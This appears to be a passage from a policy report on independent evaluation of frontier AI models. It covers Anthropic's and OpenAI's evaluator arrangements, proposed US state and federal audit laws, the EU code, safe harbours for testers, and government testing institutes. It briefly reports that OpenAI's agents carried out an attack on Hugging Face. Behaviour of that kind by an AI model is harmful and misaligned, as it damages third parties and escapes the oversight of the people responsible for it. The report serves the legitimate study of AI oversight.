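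Anthropic argues that the work is too urgent to wait for a better way to fund it, and that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access and reporting. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. Accenture is much larger than METR or Apollo, so it could probably survive losing one client more easily.

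The arrangement is easier to defend by Anthropic's own standard of independence, which a large firm could meet while earning substantial income from Anthropic. Such a firm would fail the letter's condition, which is the better guide here because a manager at Accenture may care a great deal about one valuable partnership even if the firm could survive without it.

Accenture could ease the concern by publishing how much it earns from Anthropic-related work and by keeping Faculty's evaluators out of the joint business group. Anthropic could also ask METR to repeat a random sample of Faculty's tests. Engineering colleges in Gujarat checked pollution readings in a similar way.

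### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

In October, a few weeks before it announced its pilots, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

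OpenAI disputed this, saying it was committed to embedded evaluation and was finalising contracts with outside evaluators. The four agreements it announced the following month show that it had not abandoned the idea, but a company that wants outside evaluation could still punish staff who give evaluators more than it intended to share.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who sent an evaluator a restricted document might have broken a rule while trying to help a legitimate investigation. The dismissals alone do not prove that OpenAI retaliated. Outsiders would also need to know what the three people shared, what permission they had and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators.

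The dismissals may still have made embedded evaluation harder. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI might search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Balesni is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the fear he describes would be a natural reaction even if the dismissals were justified. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for anyone who follows it in good faith.

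### Do OpenAI's pilots meet Altman's pledge?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's evaluators had very narrow tasks and that only two of the four seemed able to speak to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

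Zvi objected that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main purpose of embedding them. He also noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it specifies no level of access.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised METR's task as extremely narrow but considered the agreements reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

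Ahmad may be right about the depth of access within each task. But an evaluator with access like an employee's could normally approach any colleague, read internal discussions and follow a problem from one project into another. METR's researchers at Anthropic have something close to this, so such access is workable despite the lack of standards. OpenAI's pilots, on the terms it announced in November, do not meet Altman's pledge.

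They could still lead to agreements that do. Balesni recalled that, shortly before he left, evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. The next negotiations will concern METR's broader monitoring review and Transluce's return in early 2027. OpenAI could then honour the pledge by giving both teams access to its internal messages and letting them speak to any employee without prior approval.

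## Can law secure independent evaluation when a company would refuse it?

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted evaluators voluntarily. Either company could let its agreements lapse, and a developer that dislikes such terms can decline to sign. A law could make every large developer accept an evaluation, but legislators would still have to decide who may carry it out, who chooses and pays the evaluators, and what the public can read.

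### How licensed verifiers would work

In June 2025 Fathom, Andrew Freedman's policy nonprofit, proposed a market in which developers would hire government-licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). Lawmakers in California, Connecticut and Virginia have since taken steps towards IVOs, according to CNBC. Fathom also helped draft a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which shows how the model would work. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026.

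1. The government sets the outcome. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh what remains. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage.
2. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan. It describes its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would get developers to correct faults.
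3. An official in the Commerce Department grants the licence if the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Several verifiers can hold licences and use different methods.
4. The developer hires one of them. The verifier monitors the developer's safety practices and reports at least every six months.
5. The official withdraws the licence if the verifier seriously departs from its plan, loses its independence, relies on obsolete methods or approves models that prove too dangerous.

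Fathom argues that this design can keep pace with the science because the law sets the goal and leaves the methods to competing verifiers. A verifier could hire a specialist for part of the work. For example, a general auditing firm might pay SecureBio to test for biological risks while remaining responsible for the result.

### Can a developer still shop for a lenient verifier?

A developer can choose among licensed verifiers, and the bill's standard leaves them plenty of room to disagree because they have to weigh benefits against risks. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives. One verifier thinks the model will speed up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives, and another thinks it will save 500. Even if both run the same tests competently, the first would pass the model and the second would fail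 it, so a developer that could predict this would hire the first.

Freedman favours government oversight. Without it, he told CNBC, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Under the bill, a verifier that approves a dangerous model could lose its licence, and therefore all its clients. It could keep the licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored, so it would have a good reason to report faults in writing.

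The strength of this threat depends on how often the government catches lenient verifiers. Suppose leniency wins a verifier extra contracts worth $10 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million in future business. If it has a 2% chance of being caught each year, leniency costs it an average of only $2 million a year. Strictness would be more profitable only if the chance of being caught exceeded 10% a year.

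Catastrophes should be much too rare to expose lenient verifiers often, so the department would have to look for poor work itself. For example, it could repeat a sample of each verifier's tests and revoke the licence of any verifier that had not followed its plan.

The bill does more to stop developers from hiding bad reports. It would require a verifier to send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not commission five assessments and show officials only the best. But the developer would still choose its verifier, as Gujarat's polluting plants chose their auditors before the experiment there.

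### Illinois's compulsory audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Its law, SB 315, covers companies that develop advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

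Under Illinois law, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the auditor is entitled to all the material it needs but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

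The audit mainly tests whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. If the framework requires two days of hacking tests before each release and staff always do them, the auditor can report full compliance, even if a proper test would take a month. The audit would still reveal broken promises, which outsiders can rarely detect.

### California's two laws

California's SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO and how it can lose that status. A developer may pay its IVO at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on relevant changes in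 its funding.

A developer might still want an audit for protection in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under the bill's 2025 version, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and anyone suing over harm from the model would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A developer therefore gains less from hiring a lenient verifier, but also has less reason to hire a strict one.

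The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. An auditor cannot review its own work, and it cannot accept a client if a business relationship would be likely to impair its judgment. For a year, it cannot assign people to audit matters that they handled as the client's employees. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules on independence instead.

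Legislators weakened one safeguard before passing AB 1405. An earlier version, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can start negotiating for one as soon as they finish. The auditor gives its report to the client, which does not have to publish it. The report must describe any serious gaps in access, but the law gives the auditor no right to the missing access.

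Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed these bills, according to CNBC. They gave up little by doing so, since SB 813 does not oblige them to do anything. OpenAI's support for the IVO provision in the federal bill means more, because that provision would probably bind OpenAI.

According to Jefferson Public Radio, Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on two questions that the new laws leave open: whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. A legal duty to admit embedded evaluators would go further than Illinois's yearly audit, and a company could not end it when a contract expired. The group can only advise, so California would probably need another law to create that duty.

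### The federal bill's two kinds of review

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, and separate assessments by an IVO. The IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough and how the developer managed its risks in practice. In the hacking example, it could object that two days of testing were too few. It would also examine risks from models that only the developer's staff use.

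Both duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The compliance audit covers those that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. IVO assessments cover those that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Each test requires revenue as well as spending, so a developer that had spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would be exempt from both duties. The Commerce official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to train.

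The bill would require a developer to give IVOs access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request. The developer could impose only security rules that were "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets. The IVO's report would have to describe any important limit on its work. The compliance auditor would have similar access, but the developer could make it read documents on site and restrict its note-taking.

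IVO assessments might start late or not at all. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the department first licensed one that could take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the department issued that licence at the end of the year, assessments would begin at the end of 2028. If an unsympathetic administration licensed nobody, assessments would never begin. The compliance audit does not depend on licensing, so it would begin a year after the bill became law.

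The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas such as auditing, according to BillTrack50. It could therefore replace Illinois's audit requirement, perhaps before the first audit took place. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. In September, Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote.

### The European code

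The European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, meaning dangers on a very large scale.

Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test these models. They can skip this step if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. Because few evaluators are available, a developer might easily meet the second exception.

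After release, signatories also have to give some evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code is more specific about access than the American measures. But developers choose the evaluators, using criteria they write and publish themselves. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show another way that it complies with the Act.

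| Measure | Who must act, and from when | Who pays | Who chooses | Access guaranteed | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State agency, by January 2028; no duty on developers | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | None | Criteria for IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, from January 2029 | Client | Client | None, but the auditor must report gaps | Register of auditors; no duty to publish audits |
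| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million, from January 2028 | Developer | Developer | All necessary material, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Large developers, a year after enactment | Developer | Developer | Necessary records, staff and systems; note-taking may be restricted | Summary and redacted report |
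| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Very large developers, a year after the first suitable licence | Developer, which hires the IVO | Developer, from those with a licence | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Report goes to the government and the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Not fixed, but access after release is free | Developer | Specified model versions and reasoning traces | Report goes to the EU's AI Office; summary where needed |

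In every case where an evaluation takes place, the developer makes the choice. None of these measures creates a common fund or assigns evaluators.

Developers also control much of what the public reads. In Illinois and under the federal compliance audit, the developer redacts the report and then publishes it. Anthropic's June policy framework, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), would have the evaluator publish its own review. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, but could criticise the developer's risk report and the developer's conduct during the review. Legislators could adopt this rule without changing who chooses or pays the evaluator.

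### What if a developer still refuses?

In Illinois, a developer that refused an audit would risk a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a citizen or a rejected auditor could not sue.

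The federal bill is tougher, because each day without the compliance audit would count as a new violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. That is about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, so a company that feared a damaging audit might still prefer to pay. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, and a company cannot simply budget for disobeying a court as it can for a fine. According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

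Developers may cooperate grudgingly more often than they openly refuse. A developer could hire an auditor but hand over documents slowly and describe every delay as a security measure. The federal bill would help by requiring IVOs to report limits on their access, so officials could see which developers kept causing the same delays.

### Would compulsory audits become box-ticking?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Such assessments can also make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. For example, a safety manager who might have welcomed a difficult question from METR could refer a compulsory auditor to the legal department.

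Gujarat's experience supports him, since more than a decade of compulsory audits there had produced many reports but little reliable information.

Supporters of legal requirements reply that voluntary tests can also be just for show, and that companies can stop them at any time. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that exist only to reassure the public. Voluntary promises have a mixed record. In July 2023, prominent AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than a year later, few of them strongly encouraged safety research or gave researchers firm protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

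O'Shaughnessy's objection is strongest for developers that already cooperate. Anthropic gives METR more than a yearly compliance audit would require, and under a law it could start doing only what was compulsory. The reply to this objection is stronger for a developer that gives no outside evaluators access, because even a routine audit would give the public more information than it has now.

A law can serve both purposes if it allows deeper voluntary work to replace the standard audit. SB 813 moves toward this by directing the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable. If Illinois did the same, a full METR review could count towards Anthropic's yearly audit as long as it covered the required subjects. Anthropic would then have less reason to replace METR with a cheaper firm.

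### Protection for uninvited evaluators

The audit laws help evaluators hired by a developer. Many useful testers work uninvited and risk being sued or losing their accounts. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects these testers if they act in good faith.

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will help people build weapons. She plans to send it 500 dangerous requests from an ordinary account, but the company's monitoring software cannot distinguish her from a criminal and suspends her account after 40. She can open another account, breaking the company's terms again, or abandon the study.

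In 2024, Shayne Longpre and his co-authors proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they tested in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly. Universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualified, so that a company would not decide alone which of its critics to protect. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

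The proposal's review of seven leading developers' policies found that none fully protected outside testers. Some paid rewards for finding security flaws, as Stanford HAI reported, but the leading companies' terms of use banned much safety research.

Legal protections for security research do not clearly cover all independent evaluations of AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said at an October 2024 workshop that the law needed to explicitly cover risks such as discrimination and harmful answers. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data is clearly doing security research, but one who shows that the chatbot encourages self-harm may not be, even though that finding could matter more.

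The European code contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators they give access to after a model's release, as long as those evaluators follow rules on, for example, user data and responsible disclosure. They also agree not to train models on the evaluators' tests without permission. This is an advance for the evaluators it covers, but researchers whom no company has selected still need the broader protection that Longpre and his co-authors proposed.

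Companies have some reason to hesitate to allow independent testing, because a criminal caught asking for weapons advice could claim to be a researcher. A company could ask testers to register beforehand, give it time to fix dangerous flaws before they publish, and keep harmful answers private. Registration should not depend on the company approving the research question, because the company could then reject the questions it feared most.

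Even a generous safe harbour protects only people who already have access to a model. It provides no money or computing power, and it does not give evaluators access to internal records, conversations with staff or unreleased models such as those METR studied at Anthropic.

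## What changes when governments arrange the testing?

A government that wants independent tests can run them itself, with public money and its own staff. Britain and the United States set up institutes to do this in 2023. Public money frees testers from relying on developers and donors, but it makes them depend on whoever governs the country. The American institute has had three names, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head.

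### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, which also runs the Alignment Project, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

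No law created either institute, so a later government could close either one without the legislature's approval. In 2025 members of both major American parties introduced bills to establish CAISI in law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model.

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That is less than METR received in contributions in 2024, and would cover about three and a half hours of Anthropic's 2026 computing expenses. Federal pay rules also make it harder to spend the money well. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government staff, and senior researchers earn at least five times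 that limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

Both institutes get access through voluntary agreements. The American institute reached its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The new agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. The institute had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A change of government can therefore change the terms of access even when the developers and testers stay the same.

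According to NIST, the two institutes tested a model together before its release in 2024, and the American centre, CAISI, later evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the models. The US government also had little to lose by criticising a Chinese company. A better test of CAISI's independence would be an unfavourable public report on an American model that the White House wanted released.

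Both countries have also used outside testers. By September 2023 the British institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was working with the research organisation RAND and the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR. The American institute chose a private company, Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models. The two agreed to develop tests together, after which developers of any size could pay Scale for testing instead of waiting for the government.

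Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, at great cost. Avoiding that cost is a real advantage for a centre with $10 million a year. But developers could choose whether to share their results with the government, so they could share only the most favourable ones. Scale also has commercial ties to the industry, and Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. The government could have reduced both problems by requiring Scale to send every result directly to the institute, and by giving Meta's models to another tester.

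### What can a public institute do that a nonprofit cannot?

Some tests require secret knowledge. Suppose an evaluator asks a model how to overcome a difficulty in designing a nuclear weapon, and the model gives a confident, detailed answer. Without classified information, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the answer would work. A government scientist with the right clearance can check the answer, and can also recognise when a model has revealed a secret.

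A nonprofit can do classified work only if a government agency sponsors its staff for security clearances and gives it the necessary information. The nonprofit then depends on that agency for permission to continue, even if it takes no government money.

Public institutes could also hold dangerous models more safely. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a computing facility that would be cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by hostile states. The proposal cited an estimate that this would take 128 to 512 advanced processors, about 1% to 3% of the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The Federation warned that without the facility, the centre would run an unacceptable risk of theft if it held a developer's weights.

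Governments may also find it easier to persuade reluctant companies. xAI had a weaker record with outside evaluators than Anthropic or OpenAI, but it signed an agreement with CAISI. A company that wants government contracts or hopes to avoid regulation has reasons to cooperate with a government that don't apply to METR.

The public may learn less from these tests than from a nonprofit's. An institute that finds that a model gives accurate advice on nuclear weapons cannot publish the answers, and may not be able to say which questions it asked. Readers would have to trust its summary, so the institute's independence matters most where a nonprofit is least able to take the institute's place.

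### The American centre under two presidents

President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 led to the founding of the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and gave it a new mission. He asked it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

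In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. This role can overlap with an examiner's, but its purpose is different. An official whose job is to keep companies cooperating may hesitate to publish a result that would make one of them withdraw.

The centre's leadership was unstable in 2026. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then served as acting director. In May, industry sources told the New York Times that CAISI had been "sidelined" (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the day after that report, so it was still attracting developers, though an institute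 can gain access to more models and still have less say over what the government does with the results.

By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. After it became CAISI, it did issue NIST guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. That guidance may help developers, but the public can't learn from it how any particular model behaved.

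Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement had changed too, and that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and money.

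Both could happen. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed that the centre's director advise the president directly and send him urgent warnings, but its plan would have written that role into law and added outside reviews of the centre's work. An informal arrangement has neither safeguard. If CAISSI withheld a report after a call from the White House, the public might never learn that the report existed.

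### The White House's unpublished testing plan

In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to plan government checks on new models before release. Under one option, the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence would have oversight. Hatheway objected that companies would help design their own review, and that the review might not stop a dangerous model from going on sale.

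On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing models' ability to hack computers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document or disclose what the tests measure or when companies would start using them.

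The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because published test questions can end up in training data and details of a successful attack could help criminals. Neither risk justifies hiding who runs the tests, how long the testers have, or what result would lead officials to recommend a delay. Outsiders need this information to tell a demanding test from a brief demonstration.

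In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that choosing security officials treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He worried that privacy, civil rights and consumer protection would receive less attention.

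*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. In early December the Force met companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies planned to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee was due to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they had kept their promises (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

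These plans leave CAISSI's future role unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what government testers are for if companies set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. Government testers could do the classified tests and repeat a sample of the private auditors' work, but the administration had not publicly given CAISSI either task by early December.

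### What the international network does

An institute that loses support at home might still have partners abroad. In November 2024 the American institute founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By 2026 the network was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

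The network's purpose changed along with its name. It now concentrates on the science of evaluation and presents good measurement as a way to help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. This may have helped keep the United States involved, since the Trump administration also wants wider adoption. The narrower purpose also makes the network less likely to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

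Members met in Seoul in 2026 around the time they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It takes an evaluator through several steps:

1. Decide what question the test should answer and define the ability to measure.
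2. Choose existing tests that measure that ability, and check whether the model might have seen the questions in training.
3. Fix the instructions, settings and marking rules. Use the same marking rules for every model.
4. Try different instructions to find out what the model can do at its best, and record every change.
5. Compare a sample of the automatic marks with human judgments.

The third and fourth steps can conflict. Suppose two models take the same hacking test with the same instructions, and one solves 40% of the tasks and the other 20%. The second model might also reach 40% with instructions that suit it better. Identical instructions are fair for comparing how the models respond to them, but they can lead evaluators to underestimate what the second model could do for a determined attacker. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore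 advises evaluators to choose how strictly to standardise the instructions based on their purpose.

This advice is useful to a new testing firm, but the guidance leaves out many of the tests most relevant to a catastrophe. It doesn't cover attempts to break through safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It mostly leaves tests of AI agents to other publications, although OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

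Agents are harder to mark automatically. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a test of an agent booking a flight might check only whether the booking was correct. An agent could pass after making a serious mistake, such as sending the traveller's passport details to the wrong company. The network plans to give more attention to agents in its next guidance.

One of its members, Canada's institute, separately argues that evaluators should disclose as much as possible, including their aims and methods, but withhold dangerous material such as biological or hacking datasets. The White House could have followed this advice and published its testing framework, describing the process but keeping the questions secret.

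The network can make results from different countries easier to compare, but its guidance on methods does not give evaluators money or access to models. The British institute could follow every step and still be unable to test a model if the developer refused access.

### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed sharing the work more broadly, through a consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators. It would coordinate evaluations, help to produce standards and connect its members with regulators.

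They were trying to solve several problems. There were few evaluators, and those working with leading developers seemed to study only the most extreme risks. Nobody was responsible for making sure that someone tested for other risks, such as damage to financial systems or global supply chains. Evaluators also had trouble sharing what they learned, and competition could lower standards.

The number of separate relationships was also a problem. Suppose five developers, six evaluators and ten governments have to agree on how to share information. They need 140 agreements if every developer deals separately with every evaluator and government, and every evaluator with every government, but 21 if each deals only with the consortium.

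The consortium would set priorities, delegate evaluations and accredit evaluators. It could also coordinate the response to a dangerous result. For example, if one evaluator found that a new training method made models much better at designing viruses, the consortium could warn other developers before they used it. A lone evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might be unable to warn them.

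Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no funder lined up. They planned to consult the interested groups, hold workshops and write a final proposal before asking for money. Developers would belong to the consortium and also be the subjects of its work. If they funded it too, the consortium would need the same safeguards as a common fund, such as not letting contributors vote on the choice of evaluators.

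Governments have since built only part of this system. Members of their network share methods, but all of them are government bodies, while developers and private evaluators attend as guests. Companies therefore cannot vote on who examines them, but the network also lacks the agreements that would give its members regular access to the companies' models.

### Do several governments reduce the dependence on one?

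Having several institutes protects against a problem in one of them. When CAISI stopped publishing test results, the British institute did not have to stop too, because it had its own budget and relationships with developers.

The protection is weaker if the institutes share a point of failure. Suppose three countries each have an institute, and each institute has a 20% chance in any year of being silenced by its own government. If those risks are independent, the chance that all three are silenced in the same year is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the main American developers stop admitting foreign testers. The chance that none of the three can report on an unreleased model then rises to about 11%, and adding more institutes would hardly reduce it.

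Most leading developers are American, and most of the rest are Chinese, but China does not belong to the network. If the US government told American companies not to share unreleased models abroad, perhaps for national security reasons, the other members would immediately lose much of their access. Britain has somewhat more influence than most because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

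Foreign governments have more power over products sold in their countries. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a developer that ignored European rules would risk losing access to a large market. But this power is weakest for models a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased ones METR studied at Anthropic.

Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement on independent evaluation in 2026. Wide support could make it more embarrassing for a developer to refuse outside testers, and governments could base common laws on their shared position. But the statement cannot replace those laws, because it does not oblige companies to open their systems.

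Governments could put more pressure on developers by making the same demand together. If Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada all refused to buy AI systems from developers that excluded independent evaluators, a developer that kept evaluators out would lose much more business than if only one of them refused. They could also accept each other's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to undergo four similar tests. American developers could still keep internal models secret, but they would lose those governments as customers.

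### Proposals to protect an American testing body

The American centre has had a small budget, unstable leadership and an unexplained halt to its test reports. The Federation of American Scientists has published plans that would address some of these problems.

Its plan for a larger centre, called CAISI+, would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff, higher pay and a five-year authorisation from Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review its work after three years. Under the plan, the White House would also study whether the centre needs new legal powers, including a right to access models.

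A multi-year budget would make it harder for one administration to underfund the centre. It would not stop a president from replacing the director, and courts might strike down a law against firing the director without good cause, as they did with similar protection at the US audit regulator.

The Federation's other plan is a federally funded research and development centre, which the government pays for but an outside organisation manages. Caltech manages NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way. The proposed National AI Laboratory would serve the Commerce Department and could pay competitive salaries, because its researchers would not be civil servants. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger one, the Federation pointed to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million.

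This design protects staff better from dismissal, since the managing organisation employs them. But the Commerce Department would still set the laboratory's goals, and Congress would have to keep funding it. The Energy Department tightened its oversight of its research centres after concerns about how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement. The Federation also presented the laboratory as a way to advance the Trump administration's agenda, including AI exports. That mission might make it awkward for staff to announce that a leading American export was unsafe.

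Recent centres of this kind have opened about 18 months after the government first announced them, so one announced in January 2027 might not begin work until the middle of 2028.

A NIST foundation would be a nonprofit, authorised by Congress, that raised private money for the agency's work. It could pay for fellowships or fill gaps when Congress cut the agency's budget. The Federation accepts that the foundation could not support a large technical programme alone. If AI companies became its main donors, it could also bring back the conflict of interest that public funding should remove. A ban on gifts from developers and their senior staff would reduce that risk but would also exclude some of the people best able to give.

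| Problem | Larger centre (CAISI+) | Federally funded research centre | NIST foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or uncertain budget | Multi-year public funding | Still needs money from Congress | Adds private money |
| Political dismissal of leaders | Little protection | Outside manager employs the staff | No effect |
| Suppressed test reports | Outside reviews may help | Depends on the contract | No effect |
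| Developers refuse access | Possible new legal powers | No power of its own | No effect |

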